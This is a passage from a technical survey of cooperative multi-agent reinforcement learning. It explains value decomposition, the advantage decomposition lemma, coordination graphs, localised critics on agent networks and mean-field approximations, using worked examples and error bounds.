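predicts the team's return, where oᵢ is what agent i observes. This is the additive decomposition. Its attraction is that each agent can pick the action with the highest value in its own part, and the resulting joint action maximises the sum. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when one agent's part increases. That monotonic decomposition keeps the same property, and it covers more Q-functions.

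Neither form can represent the two-agent game. If agent 1's part is at least as high for a as for b, a monotonic decomposition must give (a,b) at least as high a value as (b,b), but their rewards are 0 and 1. If agent 1's part is higher for b, the decomposition must give (b,a) at least as high a value as (a,a), but their rewards are 0 and 2. The table gives the fits with the smallest squared error when the four joint actions are equally common in the data.

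| Joint action | Reward | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a) | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| (a,b) and (b,a) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| (b,b) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The additive fit is off by 0.75 on every entry. The monotonic fit matches the best entry but gives (b,b) the same value as a mismatch. With either fit, the agents still choose (a,a).

That happy result depends on the data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive a formula for the best additive fit when agents chose their actions independently while collecting the data. Up to constants that cancel in the sum, agent i's part is

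Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y | s, aᵢ] − ((N − 1)/N) E[y | s],

where y is the training target, made up of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. The first term averages over whatever the other agents did. If they chose a with probability p in the two-agent game, the part for a exceeds the part for b by 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. This is the same expression as the slope in independent gradient ascent, so the additive learner also prefers b whenever p is below 1/3. The best monotonic fit switches to b at about p = 0.26, which is only a modest improvement.

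Adding agents makes the fit worse. In the version where the team earns 2 if all N agents choose a and 1 if all choose b, the additive fit to uniform data gives "all a" a value of (N + 3)/2ᴺ. With ten agents, this is about 0.013, while the true value is 2.

Splitting the team's value fails in a different way when several joint actions tie for best. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Both mismatches are optimal, so each agent's part must rank its two actions equally, which leaves the agents unable to tell a mismatch from a match. The paper proves that decomposition methods cannot represent this payoff, whereas policy gradient methods can converge in this game.

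#### Does training converge?

With several states, each round of Q-learning fits the parts to targets that contain the previous round's maximum. In ordinary tabular Q-learning, each round shrinks the distance between any two value estimates by at least the factor γ, which is why the method converges. Wang and colleagues prove that additive fitting lacks this property. They construct a problem with two agents, two states and two actions where, if the data are uniform and γ is above 0.8, the values diverge to infinity from any starting point. VDN also diverged on this problem.

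For example, suppose three agents stay in a state with estimated value c > 0 if at least two choose action 1, and otherwise move to a state worth nothing. Staying is worth γc. The additive fit credits each agent with its separate effect on staying, and these add up to 1.25γc when all three choose action 1. The next round uses that inflated value as its target, so the estimate grows without limit if γ is above 0.8. The inflation factor increases roughly as √N. Under the same majority rule, it is 1.73 for nine agents and 4.5 for 101, so the threshold for γ falls to 0.58 and 0.22, respectively.

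Training on data from the current policy helps. Wang and colleagues prove that if agents take their current best actions and explore with a small enough probability, the additive method has at least one fixed point that yields the optimal policy. This guarantee is only local. In the two-agent game, agents that mostly play b produce data in which b looks best, so the inferior corner is also a fixed point.

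The individual-global-max (IGM) condition requires that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action under Q_tot. The functions that satisfy it make up the largest class that lets agents choose separately. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning over this whole class converges to the optimal value function from any starting point, provided that every joint action occurs in the data. The XOR game shows that the theorem also needs either a unique best joint action or a rule for breaking ties. The guarantee loses most of the saving from splitting the value, because the class can represent almost any table of joint-action values and the data must cover a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

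Their analysis covers environments in which each agent's observation reveals the full state. To meet this condition in their tests on nine maps of the game StarCraft II, they appended the state to the observations. When trained on a fixed dataset, QPLEX and QTRAN, two methods designed around the IGM condition, clearly outperformed VDN.

### The advantage decomposition lemma

An exact split exists for any shared reward if each agent's part may depend on the actions of agents that come before it. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. Number the agents in any order. Let Q^m(s, a₁, …, a_m) be the expected future reward when the first m agents take the given actions and the others draw theirs from the current product policy. Then Q⁰ is V and Qᴺ is Q. Define agent m's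 advantage, given the actions of its predecessors, as

A_m = Q^m(s, a₁, …, a_m) − Q^(m−1)(s, a₁, …, a_(m−1)).

The lemma states that the joint advantage is A(s, a) = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N. The proof writes out the sum:

(Q¹ − V) + (Q² − Q¹) + … + (Q − Q^(N−1)) = Q − V.

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The lemma needs no structural assumption because no step uses any property of the reward or the transitions.

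In the two-agent game under uniform play, (a,a) has a joint advantage of 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If agent 1 chooses a, the expected reward rises from 0.75 to 1, an advantage of 0.25. If agent 2 then also chooses a, the reward rises from 1 to 2, an advantage of 1. For the joint action (a,b), agent 1's advantage is 0.25 and agent 2's is −1 if agent 1 comes first. If agent 2 comes first, its advantage is −0.25 and agent 1's is −0.5. The total is −0.75 either way, but each agent's credit depends on the order.

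Without the ordering, the agents' advantages no longer sum to the joint advantage. Each agent's advantage for a, averaged over the other's choice, is 0.25, and the two sum to 0.5. Adding V gives 1.25, the value of (a,a) in the additive fit. The additive fit is therefore the lemma without the conditioning. Its error of 0.75 is the difference between agent 2's advantage of 1 when it knows that agent 1 chose a and its advantage of 0.25 when it does not.

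Dropping the order can even reverse the sign of the predicted change in the team's value. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives a game in which the team's reward is 0 for (0,0), 2 for (0,1) or (1,0), and −1 for (1,1). If both agents choose 0 with probability 0.7, the team averages 0.75, and either agent alone would gain 0.35 by switching to 1. If both switch, the team earns −1. In the lemma, the first agent's term is +0.35, but the second's takes the first agent's switch into account and is −2.1, so the second agent has a reason not to switch. Algorithms that update agents in turn use this ordering.

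The counterfactual advantage is a common alternative that treats all agents alike. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in COMA, an actor-critic method. To get agent i's advantage, COMA subtracts from Q(s, a) the average value over agent i's own actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. For (a,a), each agent gets 2 − 1 = 1, so the advantages sum to 2, which is more than the joint advantage. These terms still give a correct policy gradient because the amount subtracted does not depend on agent i's action.

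Assigning credit well also requires accurate estimates. Kim and colleagues trained teams of three in a simplified StarCraft task in which one agent would sometimes stop acting. COMA penalised that agent slightly more than the others, while an estimator that gave every agent the same advantage could not single it out. Yet teams trained with COMA won 41% of games, compared with 54% for teams trained with the shared estimator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to COMA's reliance on one-step estimates, which are prone to large errors.

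The lemma splits the advantage but does not make it easier to learn. Agent m's term depends on the actions of agents 1 to m, so a table of the last agent's term has as many entries as the full joint table. Averaging over the later agents' actions does not help, because an exact average over nine agents with five actions each covers nearly two million combinations.

### Coordination graphs

Between one part per agent and one table for the whole team lies the coordination graph. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a graph whose edges join the pairs of agents that need to coordinate, with

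Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ),

where the second sum runs over the edges. One edge represents the two-agent game exactly. For ten agents with five actions each, a graph with all 45 pairs needs 1,125 pairwise values per state, whereas the joint table needs 9.8 million.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that some cooperative problems have optimal Q-functions that no sum of pairwise terms can represent. Its counterexample has only three agents and one step. The two-equilibrium game is another such case. With three agents, the best pairwise fit to uniform data is off by 0.125 on every entry. With ten, the best fit uses all 45 pairs but gives "all a" a value of 0.14, while the true value is 2.

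Choosing actions is also harder, because the agents can no longer maximise their parts separately. Exact maximisation takes time exponential in the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree and N − 1 for a graph that joins every pair. The problem is NP-hard on general graphs. In practice agents often use Max-Sum, in which they repeatedly exchange messages about the best value achievable for each of their actions. Max-Sum is exact on trees but has no general guarantee on graphs with cycles. It also requires communication at every step, which the stricter definitions of decentralisation do not allow.

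Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from these approximations. They assume reward-coupled agents whose reward is a sum over pairs, and each pair learns its own Q-function as if it could choose its actions freely. The error in the team's optimal Q-function is then at most

β/(1 − γ) + ε/(1 − γ) + a sampling error,

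where ε is the error of Max-Sum and β measures the conflict between pairs. A neural network adds a fourth term for the functions it cannot represent. If no agent belongs to more than one pair, β is zero.

N does not appear explicitly in this bound, but β depends on it. Up to a factor γ/(1 − γ), β is the largest gap between the sum of the pairs' separate maxima and the maximum of their sum. Suppose each of N agents picks one of two actions, and every pair earns 1 if its members choose differently. Each pair's separate maximum is 1. With three agents, at most two of the three pairs can differ, so the gap is 1. Ten agents form 45 pairs, of which at most 25 can differ, so the gap is 20. For large teams the gap is roughly N²/4. If only neighbours on a ring were paired, the gap would be at most 1 for any number of agents. The growth therefore depends on how much the choices that maximise each edge's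 reward conflict across the graph.

For ten agents and γ = 0.9, β is 20 × 9 = 180, and the first term of the bound is 1,800. The pairs' summed Q-functions exceed the true one by 180, so the bound is ten times too large. This is because β already adds up the conflict over all future steps, and dividing by 1 − γ counts those steps again. The overestimate of 180 is the same for every joint action, so it would not change which action the agents choose.

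The other terms can also depend on N. The sampling error sums the errors of N(N − 1)/2 pairwise estimates, and each extra agent adds cycles to the graph on which Max-Sum runs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding. Their method had a better trade-off between coverage and collisions than the alternatives, though with ten agents MAPPO, a widely used policy gradient method, matched its coverage at some settings, with more variable results. They also shrank the agents in the larger teams to avoid overcrowding, which made collisions easier to avoid for every method, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of N.

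## Ignoring distant agents: guarantees on networks

Coordination graphs limit how many agents' actions each term of the Q-function depends on, but every term can still depend on the global state. If agents directly affect only their neighbours, a distant agent's influence takes time to arrive and may be weak by then. A critic can therefore leave distant agents out, and the resulting error has a bound that does not depend on the number of agents.

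### The networked model

In their 2019 model, Qu and colleagues treat the agents as nodes of a graph. Agent i's next state depends on its own current state, its neighbours' current states and its own action:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s_N(1), a₁) × … × P_N(s_N′ | s_N(N), a_N),

where s_N(i) stands for the current states of agent i and its neighbours. Each agent has a local policy that sees only its own local state, and the team's reward is the average of local rewards rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ). The row of machines fits this model, because the memory m makes the last action part of the state.

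An epidemic also fits this model. A healthy node with k infected neighbours stays healthy with probability (1 − β)ᵏ, where β depends on the control measure its agent chooses, and an infected node recovers with probability δ. A node's reward is 1 while it is healthy, minus a penalty for the measure.

In the reward-coupled games of Liu and colleagues, an agent's influence stopped after one link and the split was exact. In the networks considered here, influence spreads one link further at every step, so leaving out distant agents is an approximation.

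### Why influence fades with distance

If all policies are fixed, two starting points that agree on the states and actions of every agent within κ links of agent i give it the same expected rewards up to and including step κ, even if they differ elsewhere. This is because agent i's state at step 1 depends only on the starting states and actions of agents within one link, its state at step 2 on those of agents within two links, and so on.

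From step κ + 1 on, they may differ. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the difference at step t is at most γᵗr̄ after discounting, so

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + … = r̄γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

This is the exponential decay property with c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. The proof does not involve N and assumes nothing about how strongly neighbours interact.

The decay comes entirely from discounting. Suppose agents stand in a line and each copies the previous state of its right-hand neighbour, while the agent at the right end draws a random state at every step. Agent 1, at the left end, earns 1 whenever its state is 1. If the agent κ + 1 links away has state 1 instead of 0, agent 1's reward is higher by 1 exactly κ + 1 steps later. This gain is worth γ^(κ+1) with discounting, but it is worth 1 at any distance under the long-run average objective, which does not discount.

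### Faster decay under weak interaction

An average-reward guarantee therefore needs agents' influence on one another to weaken with distance. Qu and colleagues (2020) measure the strength of each interaction by a number Cᵢⱼ. For a neighbour j, Cᵢⱼ is the most that a change in j's current state can change the probability of any event concerning agent i's next state. Cᵢᵢ is defined in the same way, but for changes in agent i's own state and action together. Their condition is that Cᵢ₁ + … + Cᵢ_N is at most some ρ below 1 for every agent i.

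The proof assigns each agent a number that bounds how much the distribution of its state differs between the two starting points. The number starts at 0 for agents within κ links of i and at 1 for all others. After each step, an agent's new number is at most the sum of the old numbers weighted by its row of C. Agent i's number is still 0 after κ steps and, because every row sums to at most ρ, at most ρᵗ after any later step t. The undiscounted reward differences add up to at most r̄ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − ρ). With discounting, the decay rate improves from γ to γρ.

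In the epidemic, each neighbour contributes β under the laxest control measure, and the node's own state contributes at least 1 − δ. With d neighbours, the condition therefore requires dβ < δ, meaning that the neighbours' chances of infecting a node must sum to less than its chance of recovering. For δ = 0.4 and β = 0.05, the total contribution is 0.8 with four neighbours, but with eight it reaches 1 and the condition fails. Adding nodes does not break the condition as long as the number of neighbours per node does not grow.

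The row of machines fails the condition. The memory records the action, so changing a machine's action changes its next state with certainty. Cᵢᵢ is therefore 1, and the neighbours add another 0.8. Starting memories can in fact persist, because an agent that repeats its last action with probability 1 − ε keeps its starting memory for about 1/ε steps, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The discounted bound with ρ = γ still holds, but the average-reward theorem does not apply.

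A different condition for the discounted case concerns only each agent's own state and action. If their distribution approaches its long-run form at a rate μᵗ under every policy, the 2019 paper obtains decay at rate γμ. Qu and colleagues also found decay to be common in problems with randomly generated transition probabilities, though such problems are unlikely to contain chains of agents that pass a signal on unchanged.

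### The Scalable Actor-Critic algorithm

The Scalable Actor-Critic algorithm of Qu and colleagues gives each agent a critic for its own local reward, with a table that covers only its κ-hop neighbourhood. The agents hold their policies fixed for T steps. After each step, agent i updates the entry for the neighbourhood's states and actions, z, as follows:

Q̂ᵢ(z) ← (1 − α)Q̂ᵢ(z) + α(rᵢ + γQ̂ᵢ(z′)),

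where α is a step size and z′ describes the neighbourhood one step later. This is ordinary temporal-difference learning, applied as if the neighbourhood were the whole system. The agents outside it do affect z′, but exponential decay limits the damage. Averaging the true Qᵢ over any distribution of outside agents changes it by at most cρ^(κ+1). Because each round of learning shrinks earlier errors by the factor γ, the table settles within a constant multiple of cρ^(κ+1) of the true Qᵢ.

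Each agent then improves its policy. Agent i moves its parameters along an estimate of the average of

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) × (1/N) × (sum of Q̂ⱼ over all agents j within κ links of i).

Each agent adds its neighbours' critics because its action also affects their rewards. In the row of machines, the benefit of servicing appears almost entirely in the neighbours' critics, so with κ = 0 the agents would stop servicing.

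Leaving out the critics of agents more than κ links away adds no further error. Their tables do not have aᵢ as an input, and the average of ∇ log πᵢ over agent i's own choices is zero, because its action probabilities always sum to 1. Multiplying ∇ log πᵢ by anything that does not depend on aᵢ therefore contributes nothing on average. The only truncation error comes from the tables that remain, and for exact truncated tables it changes agent i's gradient by at most

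cLᵢρ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ),

where Lᵢ is the largest size of ∇ log πᵢ.

During training, each agent needs the states, actions and critic values of agents within κ links of it, but agents do not need to communicate after training. The 2020 version for average rewards updates the actor and critic together along a single run, with smaller steps for the actor. It subtracts a running estimate of the average reward instead of discounting.

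### Choosing how far to look

A larger κ reduces the truncation error but enlarges the Q-table. The table below assumes rewards of at most 1 and binary states and actions, so each agent multiplies the Q-table's size by 4. The "discounting only" bound is 10 × 0.9^(κ+1), from γ = 0.9. The other bound uses ρ = 0.5 and c = 2, which is the average-reward bound when each agent's total interaction is 0.5.

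| κ | Error bound, discounting only | Error bound, weak interaction | Critic entries on a path | Critic entries on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.25 | 1,024 | 67 million |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.03 | 4.2 million | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.001 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 10¹³³ |

A local Q-function lies between 0 and 10, so at κ = 10 the bound based only on discounting still allows an error of almost a third of the range. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes κ = 43, and on a path the table would then need about 10⁵² entries. This bound always holds, but it rarely justifies a small κ when γ is close to 1. The weak-interaction bound does justify one, at least on a path, where each extra link halves the error and multiplies the table size by 16. On a grid, going from κ = 2 to κ = 3 multiplies the table size by about 17 million.

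None of these numbers depends on N unless neighbourhoods grow with the team, as they do when every agent is linked to every other.

The number of samples needed is also a constraint. The 2019 theorem assumes that, under every policy and from every starting point, each combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood has at least probability σ of occurring after a fixed number of steps. With the step sizes the theorem prescribes, the number of steps needed to train the critics grows as 1/σ². Since σ cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of combinations, 1/σ² is at least a million on the path at κ = 2. It can be far larger if some actions are rare. For example, if each of the five agents there takes its less likely action 5% of the time, all five do so together with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so σ can be no larger than that. Softmax policies can push an action's probability arbitrarily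 close to zero, so the assumption holds only if something keeps these probabilities above a fixed minimum.

### Guarantees of a stationary point

The 2019 theorem bounds a weighted average of the squared gradient of J over M policy updates. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√M. The rest is an error floor,

12L²cr̄ρ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)⁵,

where L² is the sum of the agents' Lᵢ² and so grows in proportion to N. To see how large κ must be for this to be informative, compare it with the paper's own limit on the squared gradient of any policy, r̄²L²/(1 − γ)⁴. L² cancels in the comparison. With r̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and decay from discounting only, the floor is below this limit only if κ is at least 67. With interactions that total 0.5, the decay rate is 0.45 and κ = 6 is enough. The constants are probably loose, since in the paper's simulation of eight agents in a line the improvement was already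 small beyond κ = 1.

For average rewards, the 2020 theorem proves that the gradient's size repeatedly comes within any margin, however small, of a floor proportional to ρ^(κ+1), but gives no rate. Theorem 4 of the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues adds a rate, and it also replaces the table with a linear critic

Q̂ᵢ(z) = ψᵢ(z) · wᵢ,

where ψᵢ is a fixed list of features of the neighbourhood and wᵢ is the list of weights the critic learns. The analysis rests on the observation that a truncated table is itself a linear critic for the full Q-function. Each of its features is 1 for every global state and joint action that matches one particular local configuration, and 0 otherwise. The critic's error then splits into a localisation error, which shrinks as cρ^(κ+1), and a feature error, which is the distance between the best table and the closest function that the features can represent.

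With shrinking step sizes, the smallest expected squared gradient met in T steps has a bound of order

T^−(1−a) + ε² + ρ^(2(κ+1)),

where ε is the feature error and a sets how fast the actor's steps shrink. The theorem requires a to be above 3/4, so the first term falls more slowly than T^(−1/4). Reducing that term to 0.01 takes more than 10⁸ steps, before counting constants.

This changes the choice of κ. With a table, a larger κ always reduces the floor. With a fixed number of features, it may increase ε, because the same few weights have to describe many more configurations. With 16 features, agents in the paper's simulated row of machines earned less reward at κ = 3 than at κ = 1. The theorem does not cover those machines, because they fail its weak-interaction condition. It also assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at one fixed rate under every policy, which is not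 true if an agent almost always repeats its last action.

All three theorems guarantee at most an approximate stationary point, which can be the inferior corner of the two-agent game or a policy that is not even an equilibrium. A graph-colouring example in the 2020 paper shows how much harder it is to find the global optimum. Each agent repeatedly draws a colour from its own distribution and earns 1 when its colour differs from all its neighbours' colours. An average reward of 1 is possible only if the graph has a proper colouring, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard with three or more colours.

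This example has perfect decay, although Qu and colleagues give it as a reason why exponential decay cannot hold for every average-reward problem. Each colour is drawn independently of the past, so each local Q-function depends only on the agent and its immediate neighbours, and a critic with κ = 1 has no truncation error. The problem would be just as hard with discounting, because the difficulty is in choosing the policies, which accurate local critics do not make easier.

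### Near-optimality under stronger conditions

Two results guarantee more than convergence to a stationary point. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) adds an entropy bonus with weight τ to the discounted objective and lets each agent act on the states of all agents within κ links. Its benchmark is the best product policy in which every agent sees the global state.

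Localised policy iteration alternates between two steps. First, the agents estimate truncated local Q-functions for their current policies, as in Scalable Actor-Critic. Then each agent adds up the critics in its neighbourhood and, over several rounds, shifts probability towards actions with high totals, given what its neighbours currently do. The proof shows that if every agent's policy depends only weakly on distant states, this remains true after each exact update. The optimal policy therefore also depends only weakly on distant states, and ignoring states more than κ links away reduces its performance only slightly.

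If γ < 0.8, each agent's interactions total less than 1/2, and τ is large, the loss from using only κ-hop policies is at most a constant times (κ + 1)^(−μ), where μ increases as τ grows and as the interactions weaken. Localised policy iteration reaches a similar loss, plus an error that shrinks geometrically with the number of iterations.

This guarantee has little content because it requires a τ so large that the optimal policy is almost random. With two actions per agent, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.5, a decay exponent of μ = 1 requires τ of at least 217. The reward is an average over agents but the entropy is a sum, so in a team of ten, each agent's entropy has a weight of about 2,170 against a reward of at most 1. The paper's bounds imply that under the optimal policy, each agent chooses each action with a probability within about 0.0002 of 1/2.

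At γ = 0.5, the team's discounted average reward totals at most 2 over all time. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, then implies that agents choosing actions uniformly at random, whatever the state, are within 1/τ, or about 0.005, of the optimal value of the regularised objective. The theorem's bound for κ-hop policies in this case is 3.3/(κ + 1), which is larger than 1/τ until κ exceeds 700. The algorithm needs an even larger τ. Zhang and colleagues regard the limit on γ as an artefact of their proof, and the method performed well in their simulations outside the proven range, but they expect some lower limit on τ to be hard to avoid.

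The entropy bonus also removes the coordination trap, which weak interaction alone does not. In one example, two agents are each in state 1 on the next step with a probability equal to one tenth of the payoff in the two-agent game, and each earns 1 in that state. This uses an extension of the model in which neighbours' actions affect transitions. The interactions total 0.4 for each agent. If the agents ignore their states, the long-run reward is exactly one tenth of the original J, so gradient ascent that starts with both probabilities below 1/3 still ends at the inferior corner.

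Alfano and Rebeschini (2021), in *Dimension-Free Rates for Natural Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use no entropy bonus. Their policies may depend on the global state, but changing the states of agents more than r links away can change an agent's action probabilities by at most ξe^(−βr), for constants ξ and β. The transitions must satisfy a similar condition, that the influences on each agent, each multiplied by e^β for every link it crosses, total less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 1.11, slightly looser than the average-reward condition at β = 0. The machines, with a total of 1.8 or more, also fail this condition.

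Natural policy gradient approximates the advantage A(s, a) by w · ∇ log π(a | s) and moves the policy parameters along w. The bound of Alfano and Rebeschini matches that of the centralised method, except for a localisation error that does not depend on N and shrinks exponentially as the communication radius grows. The centralised bound limits the shortfall of the best policy met in training from the global optimum. One of its terms shrinks as 1/√T, another comes from sampling, and a third is

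√(ε_bias) / (1 − γ),

where ε_bias is the mean squared error of the approximation on the states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

The coordination trap reappears in this last term. The weakened game above satisfies the decay conditions, and its factor of one tenth scales every quantity equally, so the calculation can use the original payoffs. Suppose both agents almost always play b. The advantage of (a,a) is then +1, that of each mismatch is −1 and that of (b,b) is 0. With a product policy, w · ∇ log π must be a sum of one term per agent, as in additive decomposition. If the three rare joint actions have equal weight in the data, the best such sum is 0 for all three. The optimal policy always plays (a,a), where the approximation is off by 1, so the bias term is 1/(1 − γ), exactly the amount by which always playing (b,b) falls short of the optimum.

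The theorem is consistent with the counterexample because its bound is too loose there to exclude the trap. It guarantees a policy close to the global optimum only when the bias is small, which for product policies means that a sum of separate effects describes the advantage well. Problems in which agents gain mainly by changing their actions together do not meet this requirement, no matter how quickly influence fades with distance.

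| Result | Objective | Main conditions | What it certifies | How the error shrinks with κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 2019 | Discounted reward | Every local configuration occurs often enough | Small average squared gradient | ρ^(κ+1), with ρ ≤ γ |
| Qu and colleagues, 2020 | Average reward | Exponential decay, which interactions totalling less than 1 ensure | Small gradient in the limit | ρ^(κ+1) |
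| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Average reward | Interactions total less than 1; uniform mixing | Small squared gradient at the best iterate | ρ^(2(κ+1)), plus squared feature error |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Discounted reward plus entropy | γ < 0.8; interactions total less than 1/2; very large τ | Near-optimal regularised value | (κ/2 + 1)^(−μ) |
| Alfano and Rebeschini | Discounted reward | Influence on transitions and policies fades with distance | Near-optimal value if ε_bias is small | Exponentially in the communication radius |

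### Networks whose links change

All of these results assume a fixed graph. Qu and colleagues describe an extension in which the environment draws a new graph at every step, and the probability of a link between two agents falls exponentially with the distance between them. This breaks the argument that nothing from outside the neighbourhood can arrive before step κ + 1, because a direct link to a distant agent may appear at any time.

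Such links are rare, however. Suppose agents stand in a line and a link between two agents d places apart appears with probability 2^(−d). At each step, an agent then has at most a 1/16 chance of a link to anyone more than five places away. The extension proves a weaker form of decay for random graphs of this type, which is enough for a similar actor-critic algorithm. The case of an arbitrarily changing graph remains open, partly because the transition probabilities then change over time.

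## Replacing many agents by an average or a sample

Leaving out distant agents does not help when every agent is linked to every other, because the neighbourhood is then the whole team even at κ = 1. Such teams can still be tractable if the agents are interchangeable and each only slightly affects the rest. An agent then needs to know how many others are in each state, but not which ones. The mean-field approximation replaces the other agents with the share of them in each state and action.

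The machines form a team of this kind if each machine's health depends on averages over the whole team instead of on its neighbours. Eight machines can be distributed over the eight combinations of local state and action in 6,435 ways, so a table based on counts needs that many entries instead of the 17 million in the full table.

### Why the error shrinks like 1/√N

Suppose N drivers each choose road A or road B with probability 1/2, and the team's loss is the distance between the share on road A and one half. With infinitely many drivers, the share is exactly one half and the loss is zero. With 100 drivers the average loss is about 0.04, and with 10,000 it is about 0.004. The error falls tenfold when N grows a hundredfold, which is the 1/√N rate. (If the loss were the square of that distance, it would shrink faster, as 1/N.)

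*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that this rate holds over time. In its model, an agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on the shares of the team in each state and taking each action. All agents use the same policy, which depends on the agent's own state and the team's state shares. For any such policy, the average discounted reward per agent in a team of N differs from its value in an infinite team by at most C/√N, where C does not depend on N.

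Given the current states, the agents act independently, and given their actions, they move independently. The realised shares therefore differ from the expected ones by an amount of order 1/√N at each step. The error from earlier steps also carries over, and each step can multiply it by as much as

S = (1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_Π),

where L_P measures how strongly the team's shares affect one agent's next state, and L_Π how strongly they affect its choice of action. The bound on the error grows like Sᵗ, so the proof needs discounting to outpace it, which requires γS < 1.

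This condition is strict. At γ = 0.9, even if the policy ignores the shares, L_P must be below about 0.056. Changing the states of the entire team can then shift the probability of any event concerning one agent's next state by at most 0.056. For the machines, L_P is 0.8, so the theorem applies only if γ is below 0.38. The condition is sufficient for a small error but far from necessary. If every agent services its machine with a fixed probability, the approximation has no error, because the averages enter the health formula linearly.

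The agents may not need to observe the shares. In an infinite team, the starting shares and the policy determine the path the shares follow, so the agents can compute it in advance and act only on their own state and the time. The resulting policy has the same infinite-team value as the original from that starting point, and its L_Π is zero, so the 1/√N bound holds under a weaker condition.

Shocks that affect all agents at once, such as a storm that slows every driver, do not average out, however many agents there are. The survey *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with such common noise, the mean field remains random and the 1/√N error is measured relative to the average given the shock. To respond to the shock, agents would then have to observe either it or the mean field.

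### Teams with several kinds of agent

Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the team into K classes whose members are interchangeable. If each class affects the others in proportion to its share of the whole team, the error is of order

(√N₁ + … + √N_K) / N,

where N₁ to N_K are the class sizes. For equal classes this is √(K/N). With 1,000 agents, it is about 0.03 for one class, 0.1 for ten classes and 1 if every agent is its own class, before multiplying by constants.

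The error is larger if agents respond to the distribution within each class, however small the class is. The bound then contains 1/√N₁ + … + 1/√N_K. For a team of 999 trucks and one dispatcher, the first formula gives 0.03, because the dispatcher is only a thousandth of the team. The second gives 1.03, because the dispatcher's state matters as much as the states of all the trucks together, and averaging can't reduce the error in a class of one.

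### The table still grows with N

If the Q-table records only how many agents are in each combination of local state and action, its size grows polynomially in N instead of exponentially, but the exponent is large. With z combinations, the number of possible counts grows as Nᶻ⁻¹, and the usual bound on the size of the Q-table is of order Nᶻ. The machines have z = 8, so a table of counts needs about 26 billion entries for 100 machines and 2 × 10¹⁷ for 1,000.

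Gu and colleagues avoid dependence on N by having a central learner estimate the infinite team's Q-function at a grid of points and interpolate between them. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with z. For the machines, a spacing of 0.1 requires on the order of 10⁷ points, and halving the spacing multiplies that by 2⁷ = 128.

### Learning on a sample: SUBSAMPLE-MFQ

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studies a team of one global agent and N interchangeable local agents. Its algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, computes counts from k sampled local agents instead of all N. Each local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The team's reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of the local agents' rewards. The machines do not fit this model because its local agents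 don't affect one another directly.

For example, suppose a supervisor moves back and forth between a hub and one of two sites, L and R. At the hub, the supervisor chooses the next site while each worker picks up a tool for L or a tool for R. At the site, a worker earns 0.9 if its tool fits and another 0.1 if it prefers that site. In the best plan, the supervisor goes to the site most workers prefer and every worker brings the right tool. The supervisor's best choice therefore depends on all the workers' preferences.

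Training is centralised and needs a simulator that can draw next states from any state and joint action. The learner keeps only k local agents and averages the local rewards over them. It starts with a Q-table of zeros. In each round, it draws m next states for every entry and replaces the entry with the reward plus γ times the average of the best current Q-values in those states. Because the k agents are interchangeable, the table can record how many are in each pair of local state and action instead of tracking each agent. With two local states and two local actions, it has at most 4k⁴ entries for each state and action of the global agent. That bound is 40,000 for k = 10, 400 million for k = 100 and 4 × 10¹² for counts over 1,000 agents.

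At every step of execution, the global agent samples k local agents and looks up its action in the learned policy. Each local agent samples k − 1 others, adds itself, and looks up its action the same way. Agents must therefore observe the global state and the states of a new sample of others at every step.

#### The bound and the idea of its proof

The benchmark is the best joint policy, with every agent's state visible. The theorem states that, with high probability, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ falls short of it by at most

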